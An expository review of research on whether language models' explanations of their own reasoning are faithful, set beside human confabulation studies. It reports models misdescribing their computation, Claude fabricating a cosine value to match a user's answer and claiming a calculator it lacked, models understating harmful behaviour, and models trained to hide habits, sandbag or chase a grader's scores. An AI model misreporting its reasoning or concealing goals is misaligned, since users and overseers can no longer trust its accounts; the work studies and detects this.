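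The snow scene had reached only the right hemisphere, which couldn't speak. The left hemisphere had information about the bird's foot and, because the patient could see his own hands, about the shovel. A chicken shed connects the two. The patient also said that the chicken went with the claw. That reason was probably grounded, since the hemisphere that received the picture of the foot also guided his right hand and produced his words. He gave both reasons in one reply, and a listener could not have told which was invented.

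Gazzaniga calls this capacity of the left hemisphere "the interpreter" and thinks it is always at work, even in healthy people. As evidence, he cites a game in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80 percent of the time, in random order, so always guessing "top" would be right 80 percent of the time. People look for a pattern and are right only 68 percent of the time, the score expected from guessing "top" on a random 80 percent of turns (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere settles on "top", while the left keeps looking for a pattern and offers a theory when asked. These results fit a general habit of finding reasons, but they don't show that most ordinary self-explanations are invented. In an intact brain, information about the snow scene can reach the areas that produce speech, so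 a healthy person has a chance of giving the right reason.

Split-brain research also depends on a small group of patients with an unusual medical history. Gazzaniga acknowledges that the first three were atypical even for this group, because their right hemispheres could handle far more language than most people's. Another patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. Smaller connections between the hemispheres survive the operation, and the two halves still seem to share a system for directing attention.

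It can be hard to tell from behavior how isolated the hemispheres are. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient and "arrow" to the other, and he drew a bow and arrow, as if his brain had combined the words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. Each hemisphere had controlled the drawing of its own word, without his brain combining the two.

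These qualifications make it risky to generalize from split-brain patients, but none of them provides a better explanation of the patient's answer about the shovel. The case shows that a person can give a fluent reason without any information about the real cause, though it doesn't show how often healthy people do this.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

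The researchers found that the model used a different method, with two paths. One path estimated the sum, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determined the answer. Neither path carried a 1, and the 9 in the tens place came from the estimate.

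The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did use a stored fact about 6 and 9, as many people do, but it was wrong about how the model handled the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise because models learn to explain addition separately from learning to do it. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through many small adjustments to its weights, which can produce methods that no textbook describes.

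### How far to trust the graph

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model to imitate the output of Claude's neurons with 30 million "features", units that respond to narrower and more recognizable patterns. To identify the features involved in addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. In these plots, a feature that tracks the approximate total appears as a diagonal band, and one that tracks last digits appears as a regular grid.

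For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. They removed the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand. The graph for the conversation in which Claude explained itself showed the same addition features as the graph for the bare sum, so the conversational setting had not made the model switch to carrying.

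To test the graph, the team changed features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became the one 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the results didn't fit the scheme perfectly.

In another test, Claude predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The first volume was published in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Claude reached that year using the same feature for 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last-digit path therefore affects Claude's answers even when the prompt doesn't look like a sum.

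The method has large gaps. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the part it misses. It also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic problem that two mechanisms with always identical outputs would count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the replacement model matched nothing in the original. The interventions only partly address this, because the answers 98 and 1998 came from Claude but the features that the researchers changed came from the replacement model. So there is good evidence that the two paths exist and affect the answer, but weaker evidence that Claude has no carry step anywhere,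 since a graph can miss a step.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

In another example from the same study, Claude had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine without a tool, but it wrote down 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) The attribution graph showed that Claude got 0.8 by working backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5.

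Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Claude away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working changed to end at the new answer. This didn't happen with the square root of 0.64, which Claude could solve. It found the square root of 64 and got the right answer whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

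In a version without a suggested answer, Claude said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so Claude was probably guessing, although it may have done some computation that the method couldn't detect.

Claude wrote the invented cosine before its final answer, so it was part of a reasoning trace. Experiments with planted hints had already shown that models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. This case shows how a hint can affect the reasoning itself. The user's answer determined a number in the middle of the argument, which Claude then presented as the result of a calculation. The graph doesn't show why Claude used the user's answer, because the method doesn't trace what causes the attention patterns.

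Barez and colleagues classify explanations like the cosine working as "actively misleading", but those like the account of 36 + 59 as "lossy, not false", because they leave out a shortcut. That seems too generous for the sum, because Claude reported a different step in place of the estimate. The explanation also came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce it. "Lossy" would be fair if Claude had also computed a carry that the graph missed, and research on other models makes that a serious possibility.

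### Rules, circles and carries in other models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with public weights, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most answers right, and that 91 percent of these neurons followed a rule a person could recognize. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. The model outputs the right answer, 158, because many of these neurons each raise its score slightly. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

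To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant rules at once did much more damage. But Nikankin and colleagues caution that they looked for types of rule that people had thought of. Their models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, while carrying requires separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might add differently.

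Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how three models represent numbers. Part of the representation grows steadily with the number, like a position along a line. The rest places the number on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle with period T, the number a has the position

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

On the circle with period 10, 36 lies six tenths of the way around and 59 lies nine tenths. Adding them gives fifteen tenths, which is one full turn plus five tenths, the position of every number that ends in 5. In school arithmetic a 1 is carried here, but on the circle a full turn doesn't change the position. On the circle with period 100, the sum lies 95 hundredths of the way around.

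When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activation for a number with the number's calculated position on the line and circles, the replacement had most of the original activation's effect on the answer. They suspect that the models combine the positions using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that step. They also think this may be only one of several methods the models use.

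Both accounts can be right, because a rule about last digits could use information from the circle with period 10. Both resemble what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, where one source of information is used for the last digit and another for the size. None of the three studies found the right-to-left procedure taught in schools. But the numbers were short, with at most two digits in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests.

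With longer numbers, researchers did find something like a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digits of the sum first, so it has to allow for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" for each column, which adds up the columns to its right with smaller and smaller weights:

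carry potential = (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + …

If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. The model's activations changed smoothly with the potential, as if it were estimating the carry. Its errors were mostly off by one and happened when the potential was close to a whole number, where a small error in the estimate would change the carry. In 36 + 59 the potential would be 1.5, far from both 1 and 2. If Claude made a similar estimate, "carried the 1" would be closer to the truth, though Claude still wouldn't be using the school method.

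A carry that researchers can read from a model's activations may still not affect the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. He tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, in 64 pairs of problems where only one digit of the answer should have changed. One method gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of cases for the fully trained model and 1.6 percent for a version from early in its training, and another method never did. Dalton acknowledges that he may have changed the wrong places, or that the model may spread the carry over many parts of its state.

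He had more success with carries that the model wrote down. When he stopped the model from attending to a written carry in its reasoning trace, its predictions for later steps or the answer changed, and the effect was larger in the later stages of training than in the earliest. So the same words can be part of the procedure when a model writes them before the answer, even if they would be an inaccurate report afterwards.

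A small model can also learn to carry without writing anything down. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stored the carry at the position of the space. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the findings on large models, because their general training data never required them to learn systematic carrying.

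### What people report about their own sums

People's reports of how they did a sum could be wrong in a similar way. Suppose a child practices problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. She can add and then subtract, or notice that the fives cancel. The shortcut should be much faster, so researchers could compare her solution time with what she says afterwards. If she began to answer almost instantly but still said she had added and subtracted, her report would probably be wrong.

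This would be close to what Claude did, since the child would also be describing a standard procedure after using a different one. But she would probably have used the longer method herself on earlier problems, so her report might be out of date rather than taken from a textbook. With more practice, she might notice the shortcut and start to report it, whereas a conversation would not change Claude's weights. Speed is also weaker evidence of method than a traced computation, since the child might answer fast only because she had become quicker at adding.

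People's reports of how they do arithmetic might also depend on how researchers ask for them. Suppose researchers told one group of adults that most people remember the answers to simple sums, and another group that most people work them out. If the first group reported remembering more often, the hints may have changed only what people reported, or they may also have changed how people solved the problems. In either case, these reports would be a poor guide to what people do without the hints.

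The wording of the request may affect Claude's explanation too. Asking it to say "briefly" how it got 95 invites a standard answer, and Lindsey and colleagues published only one such exchange. Mentioning estimates might produce a description closer to the real computation, but it would also suggest the right answer. To test whether the model knew its method, researchers would have to offer it several methods, including some it hadn't used, and see whether its choice changed with the computation.

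### Describing a sum or justifying it

A defender of Claude could say that it gave "carry the one" as a justification for its answer, not as a report of its internal computation. "How did you get that?" often means "why should I believe it?", and the carrying procedure is a good reply because every step is correct and the user can check it. A list of features for "near 36" and "ends in 9" would convince hardly anyone that the sum is exactly 95. People also justify answers this way when they give a neat proof of a result they first guessed.

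This is a reasonable defense of the explanation's usefulness, but it changes the explanation's meaning. Claude wrote "I added" and "carried", which describe supposed events. A justification such as "You can check this by adding the ones and carrying the 1" would be just as good without describing them. It could also stay the same if the model had used a different method, whereas a grounded description would have to change.

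The defense doesn't help with the cosine, because 0.8 was wrong and Claude had chosen it to produce the user's answer, so the calculation gave no reason to believe that answer. The defense partly works for the patient's remark about the shovel. A shovel is useful in a chicken shed, so he gave a possible reason for choosing one, but the researchers had asked why his hand had chosen it.

Believing that Claude carried the 1 could mislead someone who wants to predict its mistakes, though it makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, with the right last digit and the wrong tens digit. Claude's separate paths allow other errors, such as the 98 and 91 that it gave when researchers disturbed the last-digit path.

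A model's explanation that it carries digits also suggests that it can add numbers of any length, because the school procedure works the same way in every column. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that even when a model represents numbers better, its accuracy collapses on sums with more digits. An accountant who tested a model on short sums might wrongly trust it with long ones because of its explanations. Having the model write out the steps before answering, or use a calculator, would be safer.

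The cosine case could mislead users much more seriously. A student who gives Claude an answer and asks for the working may take the result as independent confirmation of the answer, when Claude has only divided the student's answer by 5. The student could discover this by asking again in a new conversation, either without the answer or with a different answer.

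## Preferences instilled by training, compared with what the model reports

One way to test a model's general self-description, such as "I care most about price", is to train preferences into the model without stating them and then ask it what they are. Tracing a sum through the model's layers can't test this kind of claim.

### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth bought condos, for example, and Thor bought refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100 and used them to score the options:

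score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value on it, rescaled to make values within the attribute's range comparable. The character always chose the option with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area, 80 for ceiling height and 20 for natural light, and ignore the other two attributes. Condo A is large with low ceilings, and condo B is smaller with high ones:

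A = (−60 × 0.9) + (80 × 0.3) + (20 × 0.5) = −20

B = (−60 × 0.4) + (80 × 0.7) + (20 × 0.6) = 44

Macbeth therefore takes B.

The researchers fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 such choices for each character. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then chose between new pairs, and the researchers calculated which weights best predicted these choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the models had learned the preferences well, though not exactly.

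The researchers then asked the models, in fresh conversations, to rate how heavily they had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without making a decision. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer their preferences from them. Their ratings correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Common sense would not have been enough to report the weights accurately. A model that knows most buyers like high ceilings could describe an ordinary buyer quite well, but Macbeth's weights were random, so he was just as likely to prefer low ones. Common sense could still have helped if training had left some of the models' original preferences in place. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions, and their ratings correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained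 models must therefore have learned something about the weights from examples that contained only choices.

### Training on correct reports

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. They then swapped the halves and did the same again. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

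Part of the gain may have come from learning how to use the scale. When asked how "heavily" an attribute counted, a model may give a high positive number for anything important, even if the character wants less of it. A model that learned to use negative numbers for those unwanted attributes would score better without knowing any more about its preferences.

The improvement also carried over to preferences the researchers had not instilled. They had the models choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, based on what the models had already learned about those characters. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

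This transfer makes the method more useful, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first experiment. Without random weights, common sense could again explain the result, because the model could use the same ideas about Jean Valjean for both the choice and the report.

### Models without training in self-report

Newer models not trained this way can also report their preferences with some accuracy. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), four models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between two drugs, policies or software products and named the attribute that had mattered most. A formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted about 80 percent of its new ones. But the attribute the model named matched the formula's decisive attribute in only 61 percent of cases.

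The formula may have caused some of these mismatches, since two attributes can matter almost equally. The models also didn't name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in less than 1 percent of cases.

A separate test used new conversations in which each model rated how decisive every attribute was but didn't have to choose. The attribute with the highest rating matched the formula's in 61 percent of cases, the same as before. On average, then, a model that had just made the choice identified its main reason no better than a fresh copy that had only seen the options.

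Untrained models describe themselves less accurately when the subject is unflattering. Blandfort and Pawar described situations to models and asked how they would behave, including whether they would tell users what they wanted to hear. The models' direct self-reports correlated with their behavior at only 0.04 and understated harmful behavior. Asking how AI assistants in general would behave removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to 0.16. How accurately a model explains its choice of cereal is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it would report its own faults.

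### How people weigh homes and movies

People can do well on a similar task. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, each described in a table of nine attributes. Participants knew they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't know they would have to report on it. Afterwards, they rated how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights calculated from the choices.

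The average participant's ratings correlated with the calculated weights at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

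People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. They might have weighed them all, relied on one, counted every attribute they cared about equally, or noted only which option was better on each. Between 35 and 47 percent identified the whole method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between people, and those who considered themselves introspective were not reliably more accurate.

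Morris and colleagues argue that these results count against the view that people are mostly unaware of how they choose. They add that studies from the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40 percent of their own participants did. Some people in the older studies may therefore have described their choices better than the researchers thought. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues also knew more about their own weights than outsiders who had seen all their choices.

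This is good evidence against a sweeping version of Nisbett and Wilson's thesis, but it doesn't contradict the stocking study. The table listed every attribute that could matter, and all were sensible reasons for choosing a home or a movie. Shoppers in the stocking study were influenced by something they would never have put on such a list. If participants had favored homes on the right of the screen, they might not have noticed, while still reporting accurately that they cared more about size than about the kitchen.

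Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models came close to the best human result, about 0.80, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The human figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the model figure pools all the characters. When Morris and colleagues pooled their participants, they got 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for movies on a similar measure. The people also had 100 recent choices to remember, while the models had none in context.

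### Does the report depend on the preference?

A trained model's report of its preferences could be accurate without being caused by them. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) points out that training may have two separate effects. Examples of Macbeth's choices might make a model choose condos with high ceilings and also make it more likely to say that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The report would then match the choices because both came from the same examples.

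To look for a connection, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. Early in training, the choices of the largest model, with 32 billion weights, correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to give reports.

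The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become accurate. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their preferences, which the researchers can't fully explain. In Google's Gemma 4 family, only the larger of two models learned to report accurately. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, so the delay seen in Qwen3 is not a general rule.

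Atkinson and colleagues suspected that reports become accurate when a model stores the preference in an early enough layer. A preference stored in a late layer can still affect the choice between A and B, but may come too late for the layers that put it into words. In the accurate version of the large model, the important parts of the adapter were indeed five or six layers earlier. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model, and its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40. When they trained only later layers, its reports were useless or worse.

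If reports depend on preferences, choosing and reporting should also use some of the same components. For each of 32 new characters, the researchers trained one small adapter on top of the early version of the large model and another on top of the late version. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

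These scores only estimate what each component does, so the researchers also switched off all but the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is direct evidence that choosing and reporting shared more components in these models.

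But the accurate reporters were all built on the same late version and the inaccurate ones all on the same early version, so the underlying model's longer training may explain some of the difference. Within the early version, the characters it described more accurately also tended to have more similar patterns, but the correlation was only 0.20. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method can't establish whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be confabulating and just happen to be correct.

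### Explanations that keep up with behavior

A model's behavior can change after it has learned to explain itself. If it learned from examples of correct explanations, it might keep describing how it used to behave.

*Introspective Coupling* tests this mainly with Qwen3-8B. The researchers recorded how the model answered questions with and without a hint, then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The explanations counted as correct were all based on the model's original behavior. The training also penalized changes in that behavior, but some of the model's answers changed anyway. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The explanation it learned, that its answer would change, would no longer be correct.

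When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model favored the one that fit its current behavior 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent when the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit and 63 percent when it decided whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more, and its explanations fit its original behavior better than its current behavior.

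The researchers think a model learns to describe its current behavior if most of its training explanations remain true of that behavior. When they set the share of true explanations directly, about 70 percent was enough, but at 60 percent or below the model's explanations were poor by either standard. They acknowledge that some of their other results don't fit this account.

They also trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without giving it any explanations for those answers. It still described the effect of the hint correctly for 90.5 percent of these questions, and it could not have copied these explanations from its training examples.

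The model's answers and explanations appeared to be linked internally. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, the resulting changes in the answer and explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

These explanations are predictions about what the model would answer without the hint. A model could get them right by working out that answer and comparing it with the one it gave, even if it had no record of how the hint had affected it. The explanations would still be useful to someone who wants to know whether a hint mattered. But each model learned about only one type of cue and described it with a stock sentence, so the results don't show that this training improves explanations in general.

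### Getting models to reveal hidden habits

Similar training can help researchers find a model's hidden habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B different habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own habit.

They tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden habits, which other researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator identified the habit in 59 percent of its attempts with the adapter and 53 percent with the next best tool. Larger models benefited more. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions on habits similar to those in the training rose from 38 percent in the smallest model tested to 77 percent in the largest. The share was below 10 percent at every size without the adapter.

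The adapter worked less well on habits the model had before the adapter's training began. It correctly described two such habits in 8 to 10 percent of responses, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the researchers added the same habits afterwards. On models that were not deliberately underperforming, 15.8 percent of responses falsely claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 33 percent that claimed it on two models that were.

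One test model had learned dozens of habits that all served a hidden goal of getting high scores from the system that graded its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal. An auditor could use such a list to decide what to investigate, but would still have to work out why the model had those habits.

### A lasting preference and a single decision

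Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They also point out that the study concerns stable traits, which a model might report from stored knowledge about itself. A model that has stored the fact "Macbeth likes high ceilings" can repeat it without observing any decision.

The wording of the question makes this problem worse, because Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute "while making your decision" but told them not to give a decision. The model may have compared the two condos internally before it answered, or just recalled what Macbeth usually likes. The ratings could be equally accurate either way, but in the second case there would have been no decision to describe.

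A list of weights also assumes that the attributes add up. Someone who rejects every apartment above a certain noise level, and otherwise cares only about price, doesn't trade the two off at a fixed rate. The calculated weights would misdescribe that person's choices, so an accurate self-report might look wrong. Plunkett and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their models on choices that followed the formula exactly, but a model's own preferences may not follow it.

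Even a perfect list of weights can't explain every choice. Suppose a model that gives ceiling height the most weight recommends the condo with the lower ceilings. It may have misread a number, or the user may have mentioned liking the other building. "I care most about ceiling height" would still be true of the model in general but would be the wrong explanation for that recommendation.

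## Whether self-explanations beat an outside observer's

If a model's statement about itself rests on privileged access, it should be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has the same public evidence. If it is no more accurate, users could learn just as much by asking the observer. Psychologists have made the same comparison for people, as Morris and colleagues did in their study of homes and movies. For a language model, the observer is usually another model.

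### Predicting the next case

An accurate explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model gives the patient's age as its reason for diagnosing heart disease, the reader will expect a different answer for a much younger patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

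The researchers drew 7,000 pairs of related cases from seven datasets. Three were medical, and the others covered employee turnover, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw both cases and the first answer, then predicted how the first model would answer the other case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results from five predictors.

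Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, compares the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The bottom of the fraction is the share of guesses that were wrong without the explanation, so the gain is the net share of those errors that the explanation removed. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative number means that the explanation did harm. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50 to 82.05 percent:

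(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

GPT-5.2's explanations removed about 35 percent of the errors. Across all 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37 percent for a small Gemma 3 model. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

No explanation could have removed every error, because some models answer the same case differently from run to run. But a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every case would have had a gain of 78 percent, and the measured gain was only 36 percent.

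Some of the gain came from reducing a bias in the predictors, which predicted too often that the model would give different answers to two slightly different cases. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent with it. An explanation might reduce this bias just by making the first answer sound settled. The two strongest predictors, which were less biased in this way, gained only about 5 points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

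### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the gain depended on self-knowledge by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain from each kind of explanation for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
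| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. Five predictors then guessed GPT-5.2's answer for a related case, an employee with more education who had been at the company longer. All five were correct after reading GPT-5.2's own explanation and incorrect after reading Sonnet's.

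Such cases were rare, since an explanation borrowed from another model provided about 90 percent of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, predictors were wrong about 28 percent of the time without an explanation. Self-explanations had an advantage of 4.3 percent of those errors, or about one extra correct guess per hundred. Most of the benefit apparently came from a sensible account of why any capable model would give that answer, which Nisbett and Wilson would have called a shared causal theory.

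The small advantage that remains doesn't seem to come entirely from the reasoning trace, which a model can consult and an outsider cannot. The Gemma 3 models write no such trace and still had an advantage, and GPT-5.2 kept its advantage when the researchers turned its reasoning off. However, these results cover explanations given before the answer as well as after it, because Mayne and colleagues randomly varied the order.

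### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading 5 to 15 percent of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little too strong, because the predictors would have gotten some of these cases wrong even without the explanation.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

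Explanations of moral dilemmas helped predictors least, with an average gain of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diabetes cases. For Gemma 3 12B the gain on moral dilemmas was −30 percent, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. In the income cases, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so these results don't mean that models generally hide their biases.

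### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own behavior rather than explain it. A typical question gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

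The researchers then trained models on each other's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 percent of the time, but GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8 percent of the time after training on the same number of examples. Llama predicted 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's answers, while GPT-4o predicted 49.4 percent of its own. The advantage in predicting one's own answers therefore didn't depend on which model was more capable, and giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't remove it.

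Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior then matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent, although this training included no predictions.

The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would be swayed by a hint or by a user asking "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

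### The self-simulation objection

Binder and colleagues suspect that their models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Mount", a model might internally work out that it would continue with "Fuji", then pick out the "u". This would explain why models fail at such questions about their long answers, since a model probably can't compose a whole story within a forward pass.

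Self-simulation is a kind of privileged access, because GPT-4o cannot run Llama's weights. But computing an answer again is different from reporting how one reached it. If someone is asked whether her answer to 17 × 6 would be even, she can multiply, get 102 and say yes without knowing how her brain multiplies. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They point out that a model also uses its internal states to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection. Lindsey similarly thinks models are better at predicting themselves because they can use their own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of how they process those concepts.

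### When the observer is a near twin

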